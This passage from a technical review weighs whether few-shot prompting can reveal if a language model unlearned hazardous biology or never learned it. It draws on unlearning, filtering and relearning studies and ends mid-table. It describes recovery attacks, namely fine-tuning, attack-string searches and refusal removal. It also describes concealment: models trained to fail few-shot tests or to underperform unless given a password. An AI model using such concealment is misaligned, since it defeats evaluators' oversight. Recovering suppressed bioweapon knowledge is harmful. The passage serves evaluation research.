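The restoration test assumes that examples do little for a model that never learned the subject. But O'Brien and colleagues found that, when given examples, their models trained on filtered data scored higher than models that had learned the biology and then undergone circuit breaking, a form of unlearning. An evaluator relying on the test would have concluded that the filtered models had learned the biology and the others had not.

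### Three kinds of model from one recipe

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture, on 550 billion tokens of text. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion mixed more web pages with scientific papers, Wikipedia and worked tasks. They trained one model on all of this text and the others only on text that passed a filter, repeating some of the filtered text so that every model trained on the same amount.

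The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on the target subject. The strict version removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.4% of documents in the first phase and 9.4% in the second. In milder versions, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in one or both phases and kept some of them.

The table gives accuracy with no examples in the prompt. The first column of scores is for the 868 WMDP-Bio questions that are hard to guess, and the second is for the version without the answer options. The general knowledge score is from MMLU.

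| Filter in first phase, second phase | Guess-resistant | Options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords, keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords, keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier in both | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Keywords and classifier, keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

The filtered models score about as well as random guessing when the options are hidden, but 9 to 12 points above it when the options are visible, far more than sampling error can explain.

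The team made unlearned models by applying circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. They also made a second version with latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour and then trains against it. Without examples, these models scored slightly below the filtered ones when the options were visible and slightly above them when they were hidden.

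This is close to an ideal design for the restoration test. The original, unlearned and never-trained models have the same architecture and amount of training text, so a difference in how they respond to examples is hard to attribute to anything but the filtering or the unlearning. The design is also expensive. A single training run took more than 15,000 GPU hours, and the project's computing contract cost $476,000.

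### The test with sixteen examples

O'Brien and colleagues put 16 held-out questions with their answers in the prompt and ran the test three times. The filtered models scored below the unfiltered model but above the circuit-broken ones. If examples easily revived suppressed knowledge, the circuit-broken models should have outscored the filtered ones and come closer to the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models lowered their few-shot scores.

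The hypothesis is about gains in score, however, and these are the scores themselves. The researchers plotted the few-shot scores as bars without printing the values, so nobody can calculate exact gains from the published results. The order of the scores doesn't show which models gained more, because the circuit-broken models started lower on the multiple-choice questions. The two invented cases below both fit that order.

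| | Filtered model | Circuit-broken model | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 34% → 38% | 28% → 36% | +4 points |
| Case 2 | 34% → 38% | 28% → 29% | −3 points |

In case 1, the circuit-broken model gains twice as much as the filtered one, as the hypothesis predicts, but doesn't catch up. In case 2, it hardly changes.

O'Brien and colleagues describe the models that combined filtering with circuit breaking as having scores on the other tests "comparable" to those of models with only one of the two safeguards. If the combined models really matched the filtered ones without the examples and scored lower with them, the examples must have helped the filtered models more. This suggests that the filtered models gained something from the examples and that circuit breaking prevented the gain, but the evidence is weak because "comparable" is imprecise.

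The circuit-broken models' low scores also fit earlier results. Diamant and colleagues found that solved questions from the removed subject lowered the scores of most unlearned models, possibly because the subject's vocabulary triggered the suppression, and sixteen biology questions contain a lot of that vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues didn't try examples from a neighbouring subject, which might have worked better. They also used only one number of examples, so the experiment doesn't give a restoration curve or show how quickly restoration happens.

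The team also ran an automated search for a string of tokens that would make a model answer 32 held-out questions correctly, then put the string before the scored questions. This reversed the order, with the circuit-broken models scoring higher on average than the filtered ones. Feng and colleagues object that such a string can carry information or improve guessing, but the filtered models faced the same kind of attack, so they had the same chance to benefit. The result suggests that the circuit-broken models still held knowledge that the filtered models lacked, and that 16 ordinary examples did not bring it out. The search needs the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next tokens, which many commercial services don't reveal in full.

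### Why a model with little to recall might gain

A greater willingness to answer is the least likely explanation. Both kinds of model were trained on many worked tasks, including multiple-choice questions. Since the extra practice with nearly 99,000 such questions added only about 2 points, 16 examples probably don't add much by teaching the format.

Better guessing is more plausible. Three results from O'Brien and colleagues suggest that their filtered models can exploit patterns in the options:

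- On the 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, two filtered models scored 49% and 57%. On the remaining questions they scored about 34%.
- The researchers searched for a change to the models' activations that would improve their answers to 32 held-out questions. It was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed when the options were hidden. They suspect that the models had picked up general tricks for choosing among options.
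- They had a language model rewrite papers on the target subject with false information and mixed the results into the filtered models' training. They expected this to make the models more ignorant, but it often raised their scores. False statements shouldn't teach correct answers, so they suspect that the text made the models more attuned to biology concepts, which helped them exploit patterns in the questions.

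Sixteen biology questions might have a similar but smaller effect. The examples also raised the filtered models' scores least when the options were hidden, as one would expect if the gain came from choosing among visible options.

But hiding the options also makes the questions harder for a model that knows some of the answers. The unfiltered model's score fell by nearly 7 points, compared with 7 to 12 for the filtered models. Someone who half remembers a fact may recognise it in a list but fail to recall it unaided. Similarly, a model that scores near chance with the options hidden may still have some faint knowledge, which examples might make easier to use.

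That knowledge could have leaked through the filter. The keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled test set. At that rate, it would have missed 20,000 of every million such documents in the training text. The team didn't measure how much the filter missed in the actual training text. It may have missed more than 2%, since the labelled documents were mostly scientific papers and rewrites of them. A web page that explains a relevant fact in plain language, with only one listed term, would pass.

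Even a small leak of a subject into the training data can matter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents. Some of those documents contained short French phrases, and the developers could get basic French out of the model with a suitable prompt. An evaluator who assumed that GPT-2 had never seen French might have concluded that someone had suppressed its knowledge of the language.

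O'Brien and colleagues have released models that could be used to test whether the gain comes from leaked knowledge or from guessing. One was trained on data from a much looser filter, which removed only 0.9% of the documents from the first training phase and 2% from the second. The same 16 examples should help this model more than a strictly filtered one if the gain comes from leaked knowledge, and by a similar amount if it comes from guessing. Giving the examples random answers would be a second check.

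### Other models that never saw the subject

The same researchers also tested two smaller models from work by Maini and colleagues, one trained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. Their prompts contained examples of harmful requests followed by answers that complied. After seeing these examples, the filtered model was, on average, substantially more likely than the unfiltered one to comply with new harmful requests.

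O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training text, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. A few examples can show a model that the user wants compliance, but no number of compliant answers will teach it a fact about a virus that none of them mentions. The restoration test therefore can't be applied to suppressed behaviours without new controls, though this doesn't bear directly on biology.

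Rathi and Radford trained another set of filtered models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and tried to keep out medicine but not biology. They tried discarding whole documents, and also filtering individual medical tokens, either by hiding them from the model or by not training it to predict them. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The main results come from exams, written answers and fine-tuning, not from few-shot prompts.

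Health questions contain medical words, and the filtered models used such words in their written answers, but almost always incorrectly. One answer began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Reminding the models of the topic evidently didn't draw out much medical knowledge. Some answers also fell into endless repetition, as those of unlearned models do, so strange output isn't proof that knowledge has been suppressed.

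A low answer rate doesn't prove unlearning either. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The model that had never seen the hidden medical tokens refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. They think the filtered model had learned to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. If a few examples got such a model to answer again, its score could rise through guessing alone, and it would resemble an unlearned model that had stopped giving answer letters.

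The TOFU benchmark uses profiles of invented authors, so creating a never-trained control takes much less compute. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the profiles and then make it unlearn some of them. The control is a model fine-tuned only on the profiles that the first model was supposed to keep. None of the TOFU studies discussed so far reports how such a control responds to few-shot examples, though somebody may have run the test. The few-shot evidence on knowledge in never-trained models therefore comes mainly from O'Brien and colleagues.

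### Working out a fact from the prompt

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model never trained on a subject may answer well, even without leaks or guessing, because the prompt can supply the missing knowledge. The paper calls this ununlearning and applies the term both to knowledge that a developer removed and to knowledge that the model never had.

Their illustration is a model from which the developer must remove the concept of a tiger. The model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose the removal is perfect, so that the model is exactly as if it had never encountered a tiger. It still has the concepts of cats, size and stripes, because it needs them for other animals. A user can then describe a big, striped cat, give it a name and ask questions about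 it.

In their notation, M is the original model, M̂ is the model after unlearning and X̂ is the forbidden material. Their claim is that

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂),

which means that with the right prompt, the unlearned model gives about the same results on the forbidden material as the original did without one. No method of unlearning can prevent this by removing the material more thoroughly, since a model that never saw it is already the best possible result. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to block a subject also need to filter what goes into and comes out of the model.

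The same thing could happen in the bread quiz. Model A was trained on nothing about baking, but it may have learned from texts on brewing that yeast turns sugar into alcohol and gas. If a solved example mentions that dough is a stretchy mixture containing yeast and sugar, model A can infer why a loaf has holes in it, which raises its score even though it never learned about bread.

How far this undermines the restoration test depends on the questions and on how much related knowledge the filter leaves in place. A model can work out the cause of the holes by reasoning, but not the year a particular bakery opened. O'Brien and colleagues aimed their filter at dual-use biology and tried to preserve ordinary biology, so their models had related knowledge to reason from. A more capable model should derive more from the same examples, which would make its curve less flat even if it had never learned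 the subject.

Shumailov and colleagues offer an argument but no experiments, and they assume a model that reasons well from descriptions. A 6.9-billion-parameter model probably didn't work out many virology answers from 16 unrelated questions. An evaluator can limit this kind of inference by scoring arbitrary facts that don't follow from one another, as Deeb and Roger recommend, and by checking that the examples don't define terms used in the scored questions.

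### Questions with the answer in the passage

An open-book question is the extreme case of ununlearning, because the prompt contains the answer. O'Brien and colleagues built 1,000 such questions, each based on the abstract of a paper on the target subject. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the questions so that an expert could answer without the abstract, a non-expert would struggle without it, and anyone could answer with it. They also told it to avoid making the correct option the longest. Each question has an open-book version, with the abstract in the prompt, and a closed-book version without it.

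The filtered models lacked the facts but could still read them in the abstract, so they did well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered model. The circuit-broken models often chose the wrong option even though the abstract contained the answer. Circuit breaking apparently interferes with the use of a fact whether the model remembers it or the user has just supplied it.

O'Brien and colleagues consider it a weakness of filtering that someone could connect a filtered model to a search engine and give it the missing material. They therefore recommend adding circuit breaking, although it doesn't stop every attack. After fine-tuning on the subject, none of their models resisted the open-book questions.

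An evaluator can't tell from a poor few-shot score alone whether a model never learned a fact or can't retrieve it. An open-book question helps because the model doesn't have to recall the fact. If the prompt includes a passage explaining that bakers dip pretzels in an alkaline bath, model A should be able to answer a question about what gives the crust its colour. If model B can't, ignorance of baking is unlikely to be the reason.

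### Unlearned models that can't use supplied facts

Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) found the same failure with other unlearning methods in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, a study conducted largely at Amazon. They were concerned about ordinary users. A company might have to remove a copyrighted chapter or a customer's personal records from a model's weights, but a customer who pastes those records into the prompt would still expect the model to use them.

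The researchers had two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, unlearn 5% of the author profiles in TOFU, then asked the models about those authors with and without a passage containing the answer. Another language model marked each written answer right or wrong. Its marks matched a human's on 97.5% of a sample of 120 answers.

All six methods in the main comparison reduced Gemma's performance with the passage, by 15.5% to 100%. Five of the six reduced Qwen's, by 13.4% to 100%. The exception was UNDIAL, which trains the model toward new word probabilities for the forgotten text instead of simply penalising the old ones.

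The table gives the share of correct answers from Gemma for five of those methods and for SimNPO, which the researchers tested separately.

| Unlearning method | From memory | With the answer in a passage |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 0% |
| DPO | 14% | 56% |
| NPO | 19% | 81% |
| SimNPO | 38% | 94% |
| UNDIAL | 39% | 82% |

The methods that left the model least able to recall the facts also did the most damage to its ability to answer from text in the prompt. This was clearest with RMU. When asked about the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the RMU model produced a long string of "den" syllables, even though the prompt included the relevant sentence. Yet RMU preserved general performance as well as any other method, so the failure was specific to the forgotten authors. Gradient difference had damaged the model more widely, which makes its 0% harder to interpret.

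Failures after NPO were more fluent. One passage stated that Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi. The NPO model answered that she grew up in Tokyo and described how that city's geology had influenced her writing.

Peng and colleagues attribute these failures to the training objectives. The activations that RMU distorts stay distorted when the forgotten names appear in a passage. Gradient difference similarly corrupts the model's representations of the forgotten words. NPO's penalty on the correct answer still applies when the prompt includes a passage. Peng and colleagues don't test these explanations directly, but the one for RMU fits Dang and colleagues' finding that words from the forget set can disrupt an unlearned model wherever they occur.

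The study compares how well each model answers questions from a passage before and after unlearning. It uses a TOFU model retrained without the forgotten authors only as a baseline for questions without a passage. On those questions, the UNDIAL model recalled more than the retrained model. The retrained model should be able to use the passages normally, since nothing in its training would make it treat those authors differently from other unfamiliar people. Results from O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models support this expectation for biology.

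### A reversed signature

These results suggest an opposite test to few-shot restoration, one that treats a model's failure to use a fact stated in the prompt as evidence of suppression. This test doesn't depend on finding a prompt that breaks the suppression, because the suppression itself causes the failure.

To measure it, an evaluator can compare open-book questions on the target subject with equally difficult ones on a control subject:

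reading deficit = accuracy on control passages − accuracy on target passages.

In an invented example, model A correctly answers 92% of open-book questions about geography and 90% about baking, a deficit of 2 points. Model B correctly answers 91% and 45%, a deficit of 46 points. The control passages help identify a model that reads everything badly.

Putting invented facts in the target passages, such as the yeast that a fictional bakery uses, would also help. No model could have learned them beforehand, so a model that retains knowledge of the subject would gain no advantage over one that never learned it. The surrounding vocabulary would still trigger any suppression linked to it.

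A large deficit shows only that somebody trained the model against the subject, not that the model ever knew much about it. The models in which O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking had seen little of the biology, yet they also failed the open-book questions. An evaluator who took their failure as proof of suppressed knowledge would wrongly accuse the developer of not having filtered the data.

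A model that never learned the subject could also show a deficit because it doesn't understand the subject's language. The filtered biology models could follow an abstract because they still knew general biology. Some of the models that Rathi and Radford trained knew so little medicine that they misused basic terms, and they might well misread a medical passage. The passages should therefore be short and state the answer in everyday words. Long or contradictory passages would add confusion. Even RMU models that Peng and colleagues had specially trained to read the forgotten material got only about 60% right when the evidence appeared in a long, noisy paragraph.

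A small deficit is much weaker evidence. After UNDIAL, Qwen answered 97% of the questions correctly with the passage, so an evaluator would find almost no deficit. Peng and colleagues also found a way to remove the deficit that other methods cause. They add a third term to the training objective that penalises the unlearned model when its answers to questions with a passage differ from the original model's. With this term, the RMU version of Gemma went from 0% to 99% on questions with a passage, while its score from memory rose only from 0% to 1%.

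A developer could use this extra training without trying to hide anything, because customers want a model that can read the documents they give it. The training requires only the forget set, the matching passages and the original model's answers, which the developer can compute in advance. If the practice spreads, unlearned models will pass open-book tests as easily as filtered ones do.

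## Whether restoration speed can serve as a black-box diagnostic

If a few examples restore much of a model's lost accuracy, the model probably learned the target subject. If they restore none of it, the evaluator can conclude much less, because the model may be suppressing the knowledge, may have been damaged, or may never have learned the subject. The test makes five assumptions: the knowledge survives unlearning, examples reactivate it, the same examples do little for a model never trained on the subject, an outsider can see the difference, and nobody trained the model to hide what it knows. The evidence for the first is good. The second fails for most unlearning methods researchers have tested, and an outsider has few ways to check the other three.

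### Survival of the knowledge

Using few-shot results to support this premise would be circular, so the premise needs an independent check, such as fine-tuning. If a short training run on text that doesn't contain the answers restores them, they must already have been in the weights.

Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned their unlearned models on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. The table compares the resulting biology scores with the best scores they got by putting solved questions in the prompt.

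| Unlearned model | Original | After unlearning | Best solved questions | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 64.6% | 7.4% | 25.9% | 64.7% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 64.6% | 9.7% | 27.4% | 59.9% |
| Llama, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 39.6% | 71.3% |
| Llama, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 37.6% | 69.5% |

The fine-tuning ran for 1,000 steps and took around 20 minutes on one GPU, but in most cases 100 steps were enough. The models that had unlearned WMDP material recovered in the same way. No prompt had worked well on Llama after RMU, but after fine-tuning it scored 72.0% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 71.0% before unlearning.

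The models probably didn't learn the answers afresh from the biology in ordinary web pages. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their circuit-broken and filtered models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. General text evidently doesn't teach this subject to a model that lacks it, at least not in a run of that length. Even text on the subject worked slowly. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of it, which took 305 million tokens and about 17 hours on two GPUs. For an evaluator who can train the model, fine-tuning is already close to a working diagnostic.

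Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained on text that was closer to the removed subject but still lacked the answers, so their experiments are the nearest training counterpart to a few-shot test. They had a model unlearn Harry Potter, after which it answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. They then fine-tuned it on excerpts from the books without the sentences that mention Hermione Granger, and it answered "Hermione Granger" again. In another experiment, a model that had unlearned some invented authors recovered the title of one book after training on text about the same author's other work. The title was also invented, so the model can hardly have worked it out.

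These attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time on lightly unlearned models and less often with more unlearning. Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on general paragraphs from public articles about biology. Another language model graded their written answers to WMDP questions. The original Zephyr averaged 5.92, the version unlearned with NPO averaged 1, and fine-tuning raised that version's average to 5.08. This is slightly weaker evidence than the book title result, because an article about influenza may help a model work out an answer about influenza.

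The researchers in all these studies had to infer what their unlearned models still contained. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) used small models for which the answer was certain. Kaleem trained GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base on the birth cities of 108 invented people, then had them unlearn the cities of 48 of those people. Some versions unlearned with their lower layers frozen, so anything those layers had encoded about the cities was still there. Other versions were never trained on those 48 people's birth cities.

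Kaleem then fine-tuned each model on half of the 48 people and tested it on the other half. One person's birth city reveals nothing about another's, so a model that does better on the second half than a never-taught model must have kept some information about those people. The frozen-layer models did better, and so did models that had unlearned with NPO or RMU in the usual way. But linear probes detected hardly more information about the cities in the NPO and RMU models than in the never-taught ones. That weakens the earlier evidence from Li and colleagues, whose probes found little sign of the removed knowledge in their unlearned models' activations. However, Kaleem's models are tiny, and one-word facts about invented people are very different from virology.

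The main argument against the premise is that heavy unlearning can permanently destroy knowledge. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues found that recovery became harder the further the unlearning had gone. But an unlearned model that still works well on other subjects has usually kept much of what it was supposed to forget.

### Whether examples reach what training reaches

Models that recover with one method, few-shot prompts or fine-tuning, mostly don't recover with the other. This suggests that the two methods don't draw on the same surviving knowledge in the same way. The next table compares few-shot results from Diamant and colleagues and from O'Brien and colleagues with the fine-tuning results described above.

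| Model | Solved biology questions in the prompt | Fine-tuning on text without the answers |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | No recovery | Nearly full recovery |
| NPO | No recovery | Most of the lost answer quality |
| Circuit breaking | Scores below those of filtered models | Quick recovery |
| Filtered data | Probably a small gain | No change |

An evaluator who saw only the prompt results could easily mistake the RMU, NPO and circuit-broken models for models that never learned the subject. Fine-tuning immediately distinguishes them from the filtered models. A failure to restore knowledge with examples therefore doesn't predict a failure to restore it with training. It is safer to infer that training can restore knowledge when examples can, because training can do more to the model than a prompt can and should reach any knowledge that a prompt reaches.

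The likely reason is that fine-tuning can undo the disruption that unlearning introduced, while a prompt has to work around it. Hu and colleagues thought their attack could conceivably work through in-context learning too, but they had not verified this, so their fine-tuning results are not evidence for the few-shot test.

Peleg and colleagues tested few-shot prompts on two Llama models and one Qwen model that had unlearned Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare through gradient ascent, DPO, RMU or one of two versions of NPO. Adding five solved questions about the subject to the prompt barely changed the average score for any method or model. The test was not very sensitive, because it used only 25 questions per subject, so each answer was worth 4 points. There may also have been little knowledge to restore, since even before unlearning, the three models scored only between 12.5% and 31.2%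 on a separate set of Harry Potter questions.

Their other results suggest that resistance to one kind of prompt or attack poorly predicts resistance to another. They measured how consistently a model's activations shifted in one direction when a question named the removed subject. Models with more scattered shifts did worse on the few-shot test, with a correlation of −0.51. The same measure had almost no correlation with recovery through edited activations (0.00) or through an automated search for an attack string (−0.06).

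*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by defining knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or other trigger can bring it out, and as erased if nothing short of further training can. By that definition RMU and NPO erase knowledge, although the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can bring some of it back. The definition is reasonable for describing what users can extract from a model, but it can't help an evaluator find out whether the developer filtered the data. The classification also depends on which prompts someone has tried. The paper counts circuit breaking as concealment, yet the 16 solved questions in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues didn't bring the knowledge out.

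The best case for the second premise is therefore narrow. After unlearning with ELM, Zephyr regained most of its lost accuracy when given school and college biology questions as examples, so examples can reactivate suppressed knowledge. But they often don't, and an outsider doesn't know in advance which unlearning method a developer used.

### Resistance or collapse

Damage to the model is the most easily overlooked explanation for a flat curve. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied a range of unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B using WMDP material, then gave 11 of the resulting models the same modest amount of relearning. The table shows how many points of accuracy they regained on the removed subject.

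| Effect of unlearning on the model | Methods | Points regained |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly any change | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Large change on the removed subject, small change on general text | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Large change on general text too | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0.0 to 1.2 |

The models in the bottom row had collapsed. Their scores on the removed subject had fallen to chance, but their general abilities had also suffered badly. The models in the top row regained nothing because unlearning had barely affected them. The last column alone could therefore give the false impression that gradient ascent was the most secure method.

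Ataee and Triantafillou tell these cases apart by measuring how strongly a model's prediction error responds to each weight, before and after unlearning. They do this separately for text on the removed subject, text on nearby subjects and general text. A large shift on general text indicates collapse. An outsider can't take this measurement, but a general-knowledge quiz and a few ordinary writing tasks should reveal a collapsed model just as well.

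The small study that edited an unlearned Llama model's activations contains an example of the same confusion. It fine-tuned six unlearned models on school maths problems. The model unlearned with gradient difference rose from 26.4% to 54.1% on WMDP-Bio, which could be mistaken for recovered biology knowledge, and its general-knowledge score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%. The training had repaired a broken model, and any few-shot curve measured before the repair would have been flat whether or not the biology knowledge was still there. The RMU model gives more convincing evidence of recovered biology knowledge, because it rose from 28.1% to 69.5% on WMDP-Bio while its general-knowledge score fell slightly.

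A rise in score also needs checking. In small samples, only 40% to 47% of the answers this author recovered by editing activations came with supporting reasoning. An NPO version reached 56.4% when the author compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but it wrote incoherent text whatever the question. These interventions were not few-shot prompts, but a steep few-shot curve based only on answer letters could be just as misleading.

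### How flat a never-trained model has to be

The third premise requires the curves of never-trained models to be clearly lower than those of models with suppressed knowledge, but not perfectly flat. Using written answers and arbitrary, unrelated facts gives the test its best chance of meeting this requirement, because it makes the answers harder to guess or derive.

The only direct comparison on biology counts against the premise, because filtered models scored higher than circuit-broken ones after 16 examples. The test would probably be even less reliable on a commercial model. The filtered models were small by current standards, and a much more capable model might have a fairly steep restoration curve even without any suppression.

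An evaluator should not apply a threshold set on a small open model to a much larger one. If small models that were never trained on the subject gain 6 points from eight examples, a 12-point gain in a much larger model isn't clear evidence of suppressed knowledge.

### What an outsider can and can't see

Kaleem's experiment also shows that ordinary questions barely distinguish a suppressed model from a never-taught one. For each of the 48 people, Kaleem compared how often the two models chose the right city. The comparison used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen score from one model is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that the scores don't distinguish the models. Direct questions gave values of 0.52 to 0.55 and reworded ones 0.51 to 0.58, although the suppressed models certainly still had the facts in their lower layers.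 Using the gain from relearning as the score gave 0.65 to 0.80. Kaleem didn't test few-shot prompts.

One signal that needs only the model's outputs, an unusually low probability for the correct answer, worked much better. A model that was never taught a person's birth city should not assign the true city a lower probability than other cities. Unlearning pushes that probability down, often far below its level in a never-taught model. The never-taught GPT-2 gave the right city an average log probability of −9.0, or about 1 in 8,000. The two suppressed versions averaged −28 (less than 1 in a trillion) and −46. Part of the drop was general damage, since the models also became less likely to name the birth cities of people they had never been taught about. But the probabilities of the unlearned answers fell further, and the signal identified every unlearned model that Kaleem tested.

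This signal indicates that somebody trained a model against certain answers, not that the answers are recoverable. That may be enough for an evaluator who wants to know whether a developer filtered the training data or unlearned the facts. But the comparison requires a matching model that never learned the facts and access to the probabilities of very unlikely words. A service that returns only the few most likely next words would show neither the 1 in 8,000 probability nor the one in a trillion.

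Similar gaps affect the few-shot test, as the next table shows.

| What the outsider lacks | What becomes impossible | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | Restored share and restoration speed | The number of examples that gives half of the model's own largest gain |
| A matched never-trained model | The contrast between the two gains | Open models trained on filtered data, or a quiz on an invented subject |
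| Probabilities for the answer options | Finding knowledge behind a habit of giving one letter | Letter counts, reordered options and written answers |

The first gap, the missing original score, matters most for a test of restoration speed, because speed is defined by the point where a model regains half its lost accuracy. Suppose examples raise a model's score from 27% to 45%. If the original model scored 70%, the examples have restored 42% of the lost accuracy, which is short of the halfway mark. If it scored only 47%, they have restored 90%. Without the original score, an outsider can describe the shape of the curve but can't say how fast the model recovered.

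The developer's safeguards and instructions can also affect the test results. A commercial service may add a system prompt, a set of instructions hidden from the user, and may screen both questions and answers. If the system prompt instructed a model to avoid baking questions, the model might score 10% on the bread quiz and 85% after a few solved examples, because the examples led it to answer. The evaluator could correctly conclude that the model knows about baking, but not that it had undergone unlearning. If a filter instead blocked every prompt that mentions yeast, the curve would stay flat whatever the model knew.

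Refusals need to be measured separately for the same reason. The small activation-editing study reduced refusals in one unlearned model from 98% of harmful requests to none, but the model's biology score did not improve. Stopping a model from refusing is therefore different from restoring its knowledge, and a single accuracy figure mixes the two.

A search tool can cause the opposite error. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a provider could give trusted users of a filtered model access to a database of the missing material. If the service searches that database without telling the user, and the examples make the topic clear enough to trigger a search, a model that never learned the subject will appear to remember it.

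### Models trained to pass

The fifth premise is hard to defend when the developer gains from a particular result. A developer that used unlearning but claims to have filtered its data would want a flat curve. It could get one by including few-shot prompts in the unlearning, so that the model still fails when solved questions come first. Sondej and colleagues, who had no reason to deceive evaluators, report that their method is almost perfectly robust to a handful of examples. An evaluator who only sends prompts may therefore be unable to tell effective unlearning from deliberate concealment.

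Even more simply, developers can train a model to perform badly on a subject unless the prompt contains a password, which ordinary examples won't include. The model would keep all its knowledge, pass the open-book questions and show a flat restoration curve.

More elaborate sets of tests have the same weakness. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) describes tests that compare an unlearned model with a retrained one by running both without further training. An attack that suppresses outputs by a fixed amount defeated the tests in a quarter of the settings. An outside evaluator also almost never has a retrained model to use for the comparison.

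A developer has an obvious reason to hide that a model learned about bioweapons, but little reason to make a filtered model look as if it had once known about them. The possibility of cheating therefore weakens the evidence from a flat restoration curve much more than the evidence from a steep one.

### The test as evidence with error rates

Each premise has exceptions, so a restoration curve should change an evaluator's confidence that the model once learned the subject, but not settle the question. How much it should change that confidence depends on how often models with suppressed knowledge show a steep curve and how often models never trained on the subject do.

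Suppose, purely for illustration, that the rates are 60% and 20%. An evaluator begins by thinking that suppression and ignorance are equally likely. Out of 200 such models, 100 of each kind, 60 suppressed models and 20 never-trained ones would show a steep curve. The probability of suppression after a steep curve is therefore

60 / (60 + 20) = 75%.

The other 40 suppressed models and 80 never-trained ones would show a flat curve, so the probability of suppression after a flat curve is

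40 / (40 + 80) = 33%.

The starting point matters as well. The table applies the same two rates to different initial suspicions.

| Probability of suppression before the test | After a steep curve | After a flat curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 5% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 96% | 82% |

An evaluator with good reason to distrust the developer should therefore remain suspicious after a flat curve. If the evaluator has good reason to believe the developer, a steep curve alone doesn't justify an accusation of lying.

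The calculation so far leaves out models that learned the subject and then really lost it. Suppose an evaluator considers suppression, destruction and ignorance equally likely, and that models with destroyed knowledge show a steep curve 20% of the time, like never-trained ones. Before the test, the probability that the model once learned the subject is 67%. After a flat curve it is

(40 + 80) / (40 + 80 + 80) = 60%.

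The flat curve has hardly changed the probability that the model once learned the subject. A steep curve would have raised it to 80%.

The invented rate of 60% may also be too high. Diamant and colleagues found a clear recovery in only one of their ten unlearned models. If 10% of suppressed models and 2% of never-trained ones showed a steep curve, a steep curve would raise a 50% probability of suppression to 83%, but a flat one would only lower it to 48%. One in ten isn't a usable estimate of the real rate, though, because some of the ten models may have lost their knowledge, and the study had no never-trained models to compare them with.

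No published study found so far gives the real rates for few-shot restoration, although a more thorough search might find one. Kaleem's comparison is the closest, but it covers other tests on two very small models. To estimate the rates properly, researchers would need many pairs of suppressed and never-trained models, with different unlearning methods, subjects and sizes. They would also have to define a steep curve before looking at the results. The models released by O'Brien and colleagues would be a good place to start.

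### A protocol with room for "undetermined"

An evaluator limited to queries can still get something out of the test by adding checks for the known failures. The evidence supports roughly this procedure:

1. Test general knowledge and ordinary writing first. If the model does badly at both, stop, because a collapsed model can't show what it once knew.
2. Ask the target questions without examples, both with options and with written answers. Record the answer rate, the refusals and how often the model chooses each letter. Where possible, turn off search tools and keep to one fixed version of the model.
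3. Measure a full curve, for instance with 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples.
4. Repeat the curve with examples from an unrelated subject, from a harmless neighbouring subject and from the target subject, and include a version of the last with random answers. Draw several sets of each. The neighbouring subject is the most promising, judging by the ELM models.
5. Give the same prompts to the best available reference models, ideally one trained on filtered data and one trained on everything. Treat the results as a rough guide if these models are much smaller.
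6. Ask open-book questions about invented facts on the target subject, and equally difficult ones on a control subject.
7. For questions that the model gets right only with examples, ask for an explanation and have someone who doesn't know which prompt produced it judge whether it supports the answer.

Nobody has validated this procedure as a whole. The checks also overlap, so an evaluator shouldn't multiply their results as if they were independent. For example, the same disruption that keeps a restoration curve flat can cause a model to fail the open-book questions. The next table gives the strongest conclusion that each pattern of results seems to justify.

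| Pattern of results | Verdict |
|---|---|
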